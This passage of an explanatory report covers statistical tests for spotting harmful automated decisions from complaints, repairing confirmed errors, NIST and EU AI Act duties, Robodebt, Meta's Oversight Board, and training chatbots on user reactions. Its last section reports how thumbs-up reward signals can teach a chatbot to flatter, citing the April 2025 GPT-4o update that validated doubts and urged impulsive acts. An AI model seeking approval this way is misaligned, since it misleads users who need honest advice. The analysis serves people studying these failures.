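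An example with counts gives the same result. Say the lender wrongly refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants and receives the 500 reports, one for every two mistakes. The creditor's 2,000 customers file at most 0.625 reports per mistake, so their 200 reports imply at least 320 wrong refusals, or at least 16% of them, compared with 10% of all applicants. The lender doesn't know how many mistakes it made, but it doesn't need to, because the minimum ratio between the two rates is 1.6 for any total.

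The value of $b$ must be believable, and 1.25 may be too low in this example. A borrower with a receipt knows that the lender has made a mistake, while someone misjudged in a less obvious way may never find out. If the creditor's customers file twice as many reports per mistake as other people, the guaranteed relative risk falls to 1 and the reports no longer show that the group is worse off.

### Checking after every report

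The calculation treats 40% as the group's true share of reports. With few reports, that share might be luck, since two out of five is also 40%. An ordinary statistical test can allow for luck, but only if the lender decides in advance when to check. A lender that wants to stop the harm early would rather check after every report. The group's share moves up and down by chance, so each check adds another opportunity for a false alarm. If the lender kept checking against an ordinary threshold for long enough, it would eventually get one.

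Dai, Gradu and colleagues offer several tests that remain valid under constant checking. One of them works like a gambler who bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from the group. She starts with one unit of money, and the test records the logarithm of what she has, $\omega_t^G$, which starts at zero. After report $t$ it becomes:

$$\omega_t^G=\omega_{t-1}^G+\ln\left(1+\lambda_t^G\left(\mathbf{1}[X_t\in G]-\beta\mu_G^0\right)\right)$$

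The term $\mathbf{1}[X_t\in G]$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The stake $\lambda_t^G$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using only earlier reports. If the group's true share is no more than $\beta\mu_G^0$, the gambler cannot expect to make money. Someone betting at fair or unfavourable odds has at most one chance in a hundred of ever multiplying her money a hundredfold, however long she plays. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group's share is higher than $\beta\mu_G^0$.

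The lender will probably want to test many groups at once, which creates more opportunities for a false alarm. The test therefore flags a group when $\omega_t^G$ reaches

$$\ln\left(\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability of ever flagging any group wrongly. With ten groups and $\alpha=0.1$, the gambler has to multiply her money by 100.

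Suppose the lender tests the creditor's customers with $\beta=1.5$, so the share to beat is 30%, and keeps the stake at 0.5 for simplicity. A report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If 30% of reports came from the group, the average multiplier would be 1. If the share were 40%, five reports would typically multiply her money by about 1.12, and she would typically reach 100 after about 200 reports.

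Testing a hundred groups instead of ten would raise the number of reports needed to only about 300. The size of the group matters much more. If the creditor's customers were 2% of applicants and 4% of reports, they would be just as over-represented, but the test would need nearly 3,000 reports even with the best fixed stake. It may therefore take much longer to detect that a small group is over-represented.

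If $b$ is 1.25, an alarm at $\beta=1.5$ shows a relative risk of at least 1.2. To establish a relative risk closer to 1.6, the lender can rerun the test on the same reports with a higher $\beta$, which the method permits, but it will also need to collect more reports.

### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first applied their tests to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Doctors had noticed individual cases early in 2021, and later analysis showed that the risk was concentrated in young men. The researchers ran the reports through the tests in the order they had arrived, to see how soon this pattern would have emerged.

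They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and used values of $\beta$ from 2 to 3. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports depending on the test and the value of $\beta$. The betting test needed 61 reports at $\beta=2$ and 80 at $\beta=3$. The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May and June, after 241 to 612 reports. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

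The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which illness to examine. They also had to estimate how many vaccinated people were in each group, because the government data gave age and sex separately. The test compares young men with other vaccinated people, not with unvaccinated young men, so it could not have shown by itself that the vaccine caused the illness. An alarm in February would have been a reason to start studies that could test whether it did.

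The second trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US mortgage lenders. The news organisation The Markup had already found racial disparities in loan approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

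Nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, so the researchers simulated them. In the first version, refused applicants in good financial health were the most likely to report. In the second, everyone who was refused reported, and in the third, those in the worst financial health were the most likely to report. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings. The "quick count" is a simpler test that compares a group's number of reports with the expected number, and its guarantee holds only once there are many reports.

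| Who reports most | β | Betting test: reports needed | Flagged group's true relative risk | Quick count: reports needed | Flagged group's true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 85 | 1.62 |
| Everyone equally | 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 | 69 | 1.59 |
| Financially struggling | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Financially healthy | 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 886 | 1.68 |
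| Everyone equally | 1.6 | 2,714 | 1.75 | 586 | 1.69 |
| Financially struggling | 1.6 | 1,688 | 1.71 | 271 | 1.05 |

The betting test found groups with a clearly raised risk in all of these simulations, even when most reports came from people the lender might reasonably have refused. Small increases in $\beta$ made the test far slower. At $\beta=1.8$, with healthy applicants reporting most, it needed more than 16,000 reports, so it makes sense to start with a low $\beta$ and raise it as reports accumulate.

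The quick count did badly in the last row, where the groups it flagged had a risk only 5% above average. A lender that assumed $b=4/3$ would have concluded that the risk was at least 20% above average. Some of these alarms may have been due to chance, but the assumption about reporting was also false, because one group in this simulation filed 2.7 times as many reports per harmful refusal as the average.

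The definition of harm counts refusals of financially healthy people as a share of the whole group, so a group with many healthy applicants can have a high rate of harm even if lenders treat every applicant alike. A flagged group in this trial is therefore a reason to examine the lenders' files, but it doesn't prove that they discriminated.

### Groups that stay silent

Under-reporting can hide a serious fault. Suppose the system wrongly refuses recent immigrants 1.6 times as often as the average applicant, but they file only half the average number of reports per mistake. If they are 20% of applicants, they will send 16% of the reports and appear to be treated better than everyone else. An alarm can therefore be evidence of a fault even when the lack of one is not evidence that the system works. Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give many of the people it accused adequate notice,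 so a test based on their complaints could hardly have found them.

The lender cannot tell from the reports alone how readily each group reports. It could find out by rechecking a random sample of refusals in every group and comparing the mistakes with the reports it received. But the lender could also measure the error rates directly from that sample, without the formula. For an organisation that can open its own files, reports are therefore most useful for deciding where to sample first. An outside group that cannot open them has to rely on assumptions about $b$, and should publish its result for several values of $b$.

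Reporting habits also change. In February 2026 the CFPB began making people click through three extra pages before they could complain, and consumer advocates expected fewer complaints as a result, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). A later fall in complaints might therefore not mean that credit files had improved. Comparing each group's share of reports guards against changes that discourage every group equally, because the shares stay the same, but not against news that reaches one group in particular. The CDC warns that when people hear about a vaccine's side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. A story about heart problems in young men could therefore itself produce more reports from young men.

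### False and organised reports

False reports do little damage if they come from all groups in proportion, as the mortgage simulations suggest. They are dangerous when they concentrate in one group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues give a second formula that shows how much:

$$\Pr[Y\mid G]\ge\frac{\beta-\gamma_G^{FR}}{\gamma_G^{TR}-\gamma_G^{FR}}$$

The left side is the group's actual rate of harm. $\gamma_G^{TR}$ is the rate at which harmed members of the group report, divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population, and $\gamma_G^{FR}$ is the same ratio for members who were not harmed. The formula holds only if harmed members report more often than unharmed ones. Suppose the test establishes $\beta=1.5$, harmed members report at twice the average rate, and unharmed members report at the average rate. Then at least half the group was harmed. If unharmed members instead report at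 1.5 times the average rate, the minimum falls to zero, because false reports alone could account for the excess.

A few false reports can distort the figures for a small group. If a group accounts for 5% of applicants and 25 of 500 genuine reports, someone who submits 28 false reports in its name will double its share of reports to about 10%. A company could do this to discredit a competitor's system, or people could do it to get a rule relaxed.

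Organised reporting already happens in consumer finance. National Mortgage News describes credit-repair firms that use automated systems to dispute any negative entry, hoping to remove even accurate ones. A creditor with many defaulting customers could receive many complaints without making unusual mistakes. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address 'flaws' in consumer complaint system* (2026) lists the CFPB's defences, which include planned checks of addresses and new categories for people who complain on someone else's behalf.

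Those categories let an analyst count such complaints separately instead of throwing them away. If the pattern disappears without those complaints, a few firms may have created it. The same check would have helped with the hospital's sleep specialist, and Mozilla did something similar when it excluded its two most prolific volunteers.

Duplicate reports made in good faith can also mislead. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports about events already in the database. An analyst who counts every entry as a new event will see an increase that did not happen.

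### When nobody knows the size of the population

The test requires knowing each group's share of the population. The CDC usually does not know how many people have received a vaccine, though it did for Covid-19. Mortgage data are available because a federal law requires lenders to disclose them. The lender in the running example can count how many applicants have debts with each creditor, but a consumer group collecting the same complaints could not.

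Without a baseline, people may rely on the total number of reports. BioSpace's *FDA's Own Report Shows No Child Deaths Definitively Caused by COVID Vaccination* quotes Senator Ron Johnson, who argued that the "raw number of reports" alone should have alerted officials to a problem. A high total could mean that a vaccine is dangerous, that many people received it, or that publicity encouraged reporting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) stresses that the reports are unconfirmed and that other parts of the monitoring system must help establish whether a vaccine caused the harm.

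An outsider without population figures can sometimes collect them from the people who report, as Mozilla did by counting every video its volunteers watched. This works best when people install the reporting tool before anything goes wrong, because those who join out of anger will make the system look worse than it is.

### Faults that a comparison between groups cannot find

A system can also treat everybody equally badly. Nearly all the findings that Michigan's fraud software made by itself were wrong, so a comparison between groups might have shown nothing unusual. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering affected users of all kinds, and OpenAI noticed because users' posts about it spread. To detect a fault like this, an organisation needs a different comparison, such as the number of reports per thousand users before and after an update.

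Posts are an unreliable substitute for such a count. Dai and colleagues contrast the flattery, which was easy to illustrate and often funny, with Reddit stories of people who developed spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines, but OpenAI did not act as decisively in public as it had on the flattery. Dai and colleagues suggest that the problem was harder to fix, and speculate that individual stories were also less persuasive as evidence of a pattern.

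Some faults can be identified from a single report, without statistics. One cancer patient's refusal letter, compared with Colorado's Medicaid law, would have been enough to show that the software applied a limit the law did not contain. The Hyperscribe team investigated a case in which one patient's data had contaminated another's, and could not immediately tell why. A hospital that learned of this from one doctor would have good reason to investigate without waiting for a second report.

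## How should a confirmed error change the next version?

Suppose the lender looks into the 200 reports from one creditor's customers and confirms that the creditor's data feed drops the final payment whenever someone repays early. The lender can now reverse the refusals that people appealed. But the staff who decide appeals usually cannot prevent the next wrong refusal, because they do not control the feed, the model or the minimum score.

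### From one refusal to a repair

The same refusal can come from several faults, so an investigator has to find the cause before choosing a repair. A good first step is to correct the borrower's record and run her application again. Her score rises from 570 to 650, above the minimum of 600, so the false entry was enough to cause the refusal. If she had still been refused, the investigator would have had to look for another cause.

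| Cause | What points to it | Who can usually repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correcting an entry changes the result | The organisation that supplied the entry |
| Model | The data are right, but the system scores people like this one too low | The developer |
| Threshold | The scores are sound, but most people just below the minimum would repay | The deployer |
| Rule | The software applies a condition that no law or policy contains | Whoever wrote the rule into the software |
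| Interface | People cannot enter the facts that matter, or staff misread the screen | The developer |
| Misuse | The deployer uses the system for a purpose the developer warned against | The deployer |

An error can have more than one cause. The creditor's feed produced the false entry, but the credit bureau also failed to notice a sudden rise in defaults from that creditor, and the lender refused the borrower without asking her about the debt. A change at any of these points might have prevented the refusal, but only repairing the feed would stop it from producing more false entries.

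One named person should then be responsible for the repair and have a deadline. Otherwise the appeals team may consider the matter closed once the borrower has her loan, and the data team may never hear of it. The lender's employee cannot rewrite the creditor's software, but she can keep pressing the creditor to fix it. Meanwhile, she can stop the lender's system from automatically refusing anyone because of a default this creditor reported.

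The error should also become a permanent test. Programmers keep *regression tests*, which check every new version of a program for the return of old faults. This one should send the feed the record of an invented customer who repays early, and check that the feed reports the debt as repaid. Storing the borrower's application with the answer "approve" would be the wrong test, because the scoring system cannot distinguish her false default from a real one. A version that approved her uncorrected file would also approve people with the same file who really had defaulted. Using an invented customer also means that nobody has to keep the borrower's own records for years.

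A chatbot needs a different kind of test because its answers to the same question vary. If it gives the wrong dose of a medicine in 5% of its answers, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time, and even 50 runs will miss it about 8% of the time. The developer has to repeat the question many times, in different words, and set a maximum acceptable rate of wrong answers.

The quickest repair can be a bad one. Lowering the lender's minimum score to 570 would get this borrower her loan, but it would also admit everyone else who scores between 570 and 599, including people who really did default. It also wouldn't help a customer whose true score of 640 falls to 560 because of the same false entry. Repairing the feed would help both customers without changing the standard for anyone else.

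The lender also has to recheck its past decisions. It can list every applicant whose file showed a default from this creditor, ask the creditor which of them had repaid early, and score those people again. The list should include people the lender approved, because the error may have harmed them too. A customer whose true score was 700 would have been scored 620 and still got a loan, perhaps at a higher interest rate, and would have had no refusal to appeal. Michigan's recheck of its fraud findings overturned almost 44,000 that nobody had appealed, so this step can matter more than appeals.

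Before releasing a repaired system, the lender can run the old and new versions on the same recent applications. Staff then need to examine only the cases where the two versions disagree, which is where any new errors will be. The lender should also tell the borrower what caused the error and whether it has stopped. She may have other applications pending with lenders that hold the same false entry, and she is likely to notice if the error comes back.

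### What NIST's framework asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much of this process in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Three of its provisions deal directly with feedback and appeals.

GOVERN 5.2 calls for mechanisms that let the team behind a system "regularly incorporate adjudicated feedback from relevant AI actors into system design and implementation". "Adjudicated" implies that somebody has judged the feedback before it changes the system. A successful appeal would meet this condition, but an unchecked thumbs-down would not.

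MEASURE 3.3 calls for processes through which users and affected communities can "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and for these to be "integrated into AI system evaluation metrics". MANAGE 4.1 requires plans for monitoring a system after release. These plans should include ways of "capturing and evaluating input from users and other relevant AI actors", along with appeal and override, incident response and change management. Under MANAGE 4.3, organisations should communicate errors to the people affected by them.

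NIST's accompanying playbook, as copied on myctrl.tools, suggests that organisations analyse the type, rate and results of appeals, measure how well their error reporting works, and report how long they take to respond to faults and repair them. A lender that measured only its response time could look efficient while the same fault kept recurring.

The framework sets no deadline for a repair and does not specifically mention reopening similar past decisions, so it leaves both matters to the organisation. Its wording may change because NIST is revising version 1.0. NIST will update the playbook afterwards, according to its *Manage* page.

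### Why appeals are a biased sample

An organisation that followed MEASURE 3.3 carelessly could make its system worse. Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applications and approves 6,000, and 500 of the refusals and 500 of the approvals are wrong. Appeals reveal 50 of the wrong refusals but none of the wrong approvals, because nobody appeals against an approval.

If the lender lowers its minimum score slightly, 300 refusals might become approvals. Say that 100 of these applicants would repay and 200 would not. If one wrong refusal in ten still comes to light through an appeal, the results are:

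| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong approvals | 500 | 700 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Errors that appeals reveal | 50 | 40 |

The system makes more errors than before, but a manager who looked only at appeals would see an improvement of a fifth. Retraining the model on successful appeals also pushes it towards approving more people, because all 50 new examples are cases it should have approved. In the extreme case, a model that approved everybody would have no successful appeals.

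Adding the refusals that reviewers upheld would help a little, because the training data would then include some correct refusals, but it would still include no wrong approvals. The lender eventually learns which borrowers fail to repay, but this can take years, and some of them were good risks who later lost their jobs. Repayment records also have the opposite gap from appeals, because they cannot show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

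The bias depends on the kind of system. On social media, people can complain about posts that a platform left up as well as posts that it removed, so complaints can reveal both kinds of error. But people may not report both at the same rate, and a platform that adjusted its software to reduce complaints would favour whichever side complained more.

A random audit avoids this problem because the lender, rather than the affected person, chooses which decisions to examine. Suppose it randomly selects 400 refusals and 400 approvals and investigates them thoroughly. It should find about 50 wrong refusals and 33 wrong approvals. To estimate the total number of errors, $\hat{E}$, it gives more weight to decisions that had less chance of selection:

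$$\hat{E}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of decisions the lender examined, $e_i$ is 1 if decision $i$ was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the lender would select it for examination. The lender examined one refusal in ten, so each wrong refusal counts as ten errors, for a total of 500. It examined one approval in fifteen, so each wrong approval counts as fifteen, for a total of 495. The lender can use the same weights in training so that the model learns from the two kinds of error in roughly their true proportions.

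Weighting cannot correct the appeals data in the same way. If the lender knew that exactly one wrong refusal in ten led to a successful appeal, it could multiply the 50 successful appeals by ten to get the number of wrong refusals. But it would need an audit to learn that proportion. Weighting also cannot account for the 500 wrong approvals, because none of them appear in the appeals data.

Audits have weaknesses too. An estimate from a sample of 400 refusals could easily fall anywhere between about 370 and 630. The auditors also need better evidence than the system had. If they read only the applicant's credit file, they will see a default and confirm the mistaken refusal, so they have to contact the applicant or check the entry with its source.

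The way reviewers label a sample can also change the result. Meta uses samples to estimate how common prohibited posts are on its platforms. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. An organisation can guard against this by having reviewers relabel part of the old sample under the new instructions.

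The choice of denominator matters too. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items people produced in a quarter. That could still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. We can't tell from this figure what share of Meta's removals were mistakes, which is what someone whose post was removed would want to know.

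The lender should keep its confirmed errors and its random sample as separate test sets. The confirmed errors show whether an old fault has returned, and a new version should pass all of those tests. The random sample shows how often the system wrongly refuses or wrongly approves applicants. A version that corrected all 50 appealed refusals but created 200 wrong approvals would pass the first set and fail the second. If the lender averaged the two results, it might miss the failure.

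Neither set should go into the training data, because a model can memorise the answers to individual cases without getting better at similar ones. The lender can still train on some successful appeals, as long as it holds others back for testing. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) lists feedback from corrections and appeals alongside monitoring for bias and misuse, as parts of quality assurance after release. Grouping them is sensible because the other checks can find errors that nobody has a reason to appeal.

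### When the deployer cannot make the repair

If the fault is in the model, the lender may have to persuade another company, the developer, to act. Suppose the developer sells its scoring system to 40 lenders, and one fault causes each of them to reverse three refusals a year. Each lender would see three odd cases, and the developer would learn of all 120 only if the lenders reported them.

Lenders have several reasons not to share these cases with the developer. The cases contain personal data, and a lender may worry that sharing them would break privacy law. It may also not want the developer to know how often it makes mistakes. The developer may reply that the lender chose the minimum score or is running an old version. Like the borrower, the lender then faces Balayn and colleagues' "many hands problem" of having to work out which organisation is responsible for the fault.

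A useful error report would give the developer the version of the system, the applicant's data without her name, the system's result, the correct result and the evidence for it. After repairing the model, the developer has to tell lenders which versions had the fault and which applicants it affected, because only the lenders can reopen past refusals and they cannot find the right ones without this information. A lender can write both duties into the contract when it buys the system, when it can negotiate them much more easily than after something goes wrong.

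The EU's AI Act will make some of this communication a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor how the system works and, where relevant, inform the developer. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the developer and the regulator without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident to the developer immediately. A bank can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

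Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, to check that the system still complies with the act. A system could comply and still make errors that a successful appeal would reveal, so the article does not guarantee that each error will be fixed.

Under Article 73, the developer must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, investigate them and take corrective action. The law firm Jones Walker says the reporting deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity and type. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability and enabling quick action.

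Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A scoring model that discriminated against an ethnic group would probably qualify, but a default wrongly recorded against one borrower probably would not. The developer would have to learn of that error through Article 26, which sets no deadline for reporting ordinary errors and does not require the lender to pass on every successful appeal. None of the three articles requires the lender to reopen its earlier decisions.

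According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as credit scoring, along with the other obligations for those systems. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the July 2026 amendments, explains that the EU postponed the dates because the necessary technical standards and certification bodies were not ready.

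The exemption for older systems ends when somebody substantially modifies them, which could discourage thorough repairs. A developer that learns of a fundamental fault in such a system may prefer small patches to a redesign that would bring the whole system under the act.

### Robodebt

A confirmed error may also leave the system unchanged because the organisation rejects the finding, as happened with income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, so the government could demand repayment of benefits they had been fully entitled to.

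The pilot began in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. The government kept using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government had by then wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts.

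People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes the minister Bill Shorten as saying that the tribunal made a series of decisions from 2016 on that questioned whether averaging was legal. Shorten's party was in opposition at the time, but the inquiry's own findings support his main point. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against the method in 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

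The department did not appeal against Carney's decisions or later ones like them. An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second level, making the arguments and the result public. By accepting defeat, the department dropped one person's debt each time and kept using averaging for everyone else. The commission found that this also shielded the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, from bad publicity about what the tribunal was deciding and how often.

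The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions a year for each employee, though they also had other work. Even without studying every decision closely, a clerk could have recorded the reason for each defeat in a word or two, and "averaging" would have appeared on the list repeatedly. The manager also admitted that she had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

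The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) proposes several ways to bring such decisions to people who can change the method. Services Australia, the agency that now handles welfare payments, should identify tribunal cases that raise important legal or policy issues and report them to senior officials. The Department of Social Services should tell its head about significant decisions, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions. The commission also wanted better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a general rule against collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

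Under these proposals, senior officials could no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the rulings, and outsiders could read them. But officials could still disagree with a ruling and carry on as before. A stricter rule would require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal within a fixed time or to stop using the method on anyone. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer to this, since it can require a platform to modify or abandon a system whose decisions have infringed workers' rights.

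### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review selected decisions to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave them up. The Board's job includes drawing general lessons from single cases. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts and respond publicly within 60 days to its policy recommendations, which are not binding. The Australian departments never had to respond publicly to the tribunal in this way.

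The Oversight Board corrects very few cases directly. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision per 8,600 appeals. Almost all of the Board's potential influence therefore lies in its recommendations, of which it made 48 that year.

Some of these have changed what happens to people who never appealed. In 2022 the Board considered a post from India that showed a sexual assault on a woman, and recommended an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse. Meta adopted one for certain images without nudity, with a warning screen. Over three months from December 2024, Meta found more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria. Fewer than that stayed up because of the exception, since the old rule would have removed only some of them.

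Because of another recommendation, users who appeal the removal of a post as hate speech can now explain its context, for example that it was satire. Reviewers can use this information to correct the individual decision, and Meta could also use it to identify which kinds of jokes its software keeps misclassifying.

The overall figures for implementation combine very different responses. In August 2025 the Board said that 74% of its 317 recommendations were complete, in progress or, according to Meta, work the company already did. Meta said that, as of 31 December 2025, it had committed to implementing or "exploring the feasibility" of implementing 80% of 326 recommendations. A recommendation that Meta was still studying could therefore count towards the 80%, even if Meta later rejected it.

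The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* sets out a stricter scale. It separates changes that published information demonstrates from those that Meta only reports, and has further categories for partial changes, progress and refusals. The headline percentage combines proven and unproven changes, so a recommendation's place on this scale is a better guide to whether it changed anything.

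Meta's own list for the second half of 2025 shows why the distinction matters. It covers 89 recommendations or groups of similar ones, and marks 21 as complete and 49 as in progress. One of the completed recommendations concerns CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study posts until Meta replaced it. The Board wanted former users to get access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. It said it would consider this done once Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta launched a new application page, declined to share the list for privacy reasons, and marked the recommendation complete.

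The Board also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta's update, also labelled "complete", describes improvements and continuing conversations with users but gives no survey result. The same list records Meta's commitment to both recommendations as "implementing in part", although Meta had previously agreed only to assess whether the first was feasible. "Complete" therefore seems to mean that Meta has finished what it chose to do.

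Critics doubt that this arrangement can control a company of Meta's size. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights says in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* that moderation has got worse since the Board began. He argues that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work. The Board itself admits to "frustrations" and to times when it did not have the effect it hoped for. Meta also funds the Board and has committed to doing so until 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

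Penfrat's point about power is the stronger one. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed several rules on what users could say about women and gay people. The Board called the change hasty and, in April, made 17 recommendations about it, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Years of careful work on individual rules may have little effect if the company can rewrite them all at once and consider the Board's advice afterwards. Still, the 60-day rule obliges Meta to answer that advice in public, and the Board's remit has grown. In June 2026 it published its first ruling on a permanent account ban. According to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026), the ruling sets out general principles for such bans, including a fair appeals process.

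But similar errors have continued. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing the accounts of political activists, including the "No Kings" Instagram account, during protests before the US midterm elections. The Board said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught this error. Meta had also wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules while he was running for re-election. The Board said that expert reviewers should have handled that case.

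After problems in Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections and to share the results. Four years later, Meta still publishes totals, such as how many accounts it removed, but no measure of how well its enforcement works. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether the errors of October 2026 were rare or whether such mistakes are as common as they were in 2022.

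## What happens when user feedback trains the next model?

A chatbot company can collect millions of *user signals*, such as thumbs-up clicks, regenerated answers and abandoned conversations, and train its next model to give whatever answers earn good reactions. Nobody has to confirm that an error occurred, whereas the lender had to trace the borrower's loan refusal to a broken data feed before anyone could repair it. Users supply these signals for free, so training on them is much cheaper than investigating complaints, but it corrects errors only when people notice them and react badly.

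### From a click to a reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this process in unusual detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues worked on the model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta used those chats to train later versions of the model.

Meta logs the conversations and filters out those that raise privacy or safety problems. It then samples the rest, because there are far too many to train on. Software removes near-duplicates, limits any one character to 3% of the sample and makes sure at least 10% comes from the start of a conversation.

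Next, Meta trains a model to predict how users will react. For thumbs-up clicks, this predictor reads a conversation and an answer, and gives a probability $p$ that the user will click. Training adjusts the predictor to make this quantity small:

$$-\left[s\ln p+(1-s)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the user clicked thumbs-up and 0 if not. When the user did click, the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. Silence counts as 0, so a satisfied user who never clicks is recorded the same way as a disappointed one.

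The trained predictor can score answers that no user has seen, and a company can use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, and training uses their scores as a *reward signal* to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to the same message, and the company keeps the highest-scoring one as a training example if its score is high enough.

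Rejection sampling is more conservative than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of ten answers makes a strange answer at most ten times as likely as usual to become a training example. Reinforcement learning can keep pushing the chatbot towards a strange answer as long as the predictor scores it highly.

Companies usually add several reward signals together, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he feels well and wants to stop taking his medication. One answer advises him to see his doctor first, and another congratulates him on trusting himself. A quality signal scores the cautious answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a signal that predicts thumbs-up ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.7. If the thumbs-up signal makes up a fifth of the total reward, the cautious answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62. If it makes up two fifths, the flattering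 answer wins by 0.64 to 0.60, and the chatbot learns to flatter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI thinks a shift of this kind contributed to the flattery in a version of ChatGPT that it released and withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to the GPT-4o model combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory from past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to seek approval instead of giving its best answer. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

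OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the thumbs signal probably contributed but hasn't been proven to be the only cause. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as the wrong call.

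The A/B test was poor evidence because it partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to do. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to get more thumbs-up clicks should do well on thumbs ratings whether or not its advice is good. The testers' doubts deserved more weight because they did not depend on whether users approved.

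The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

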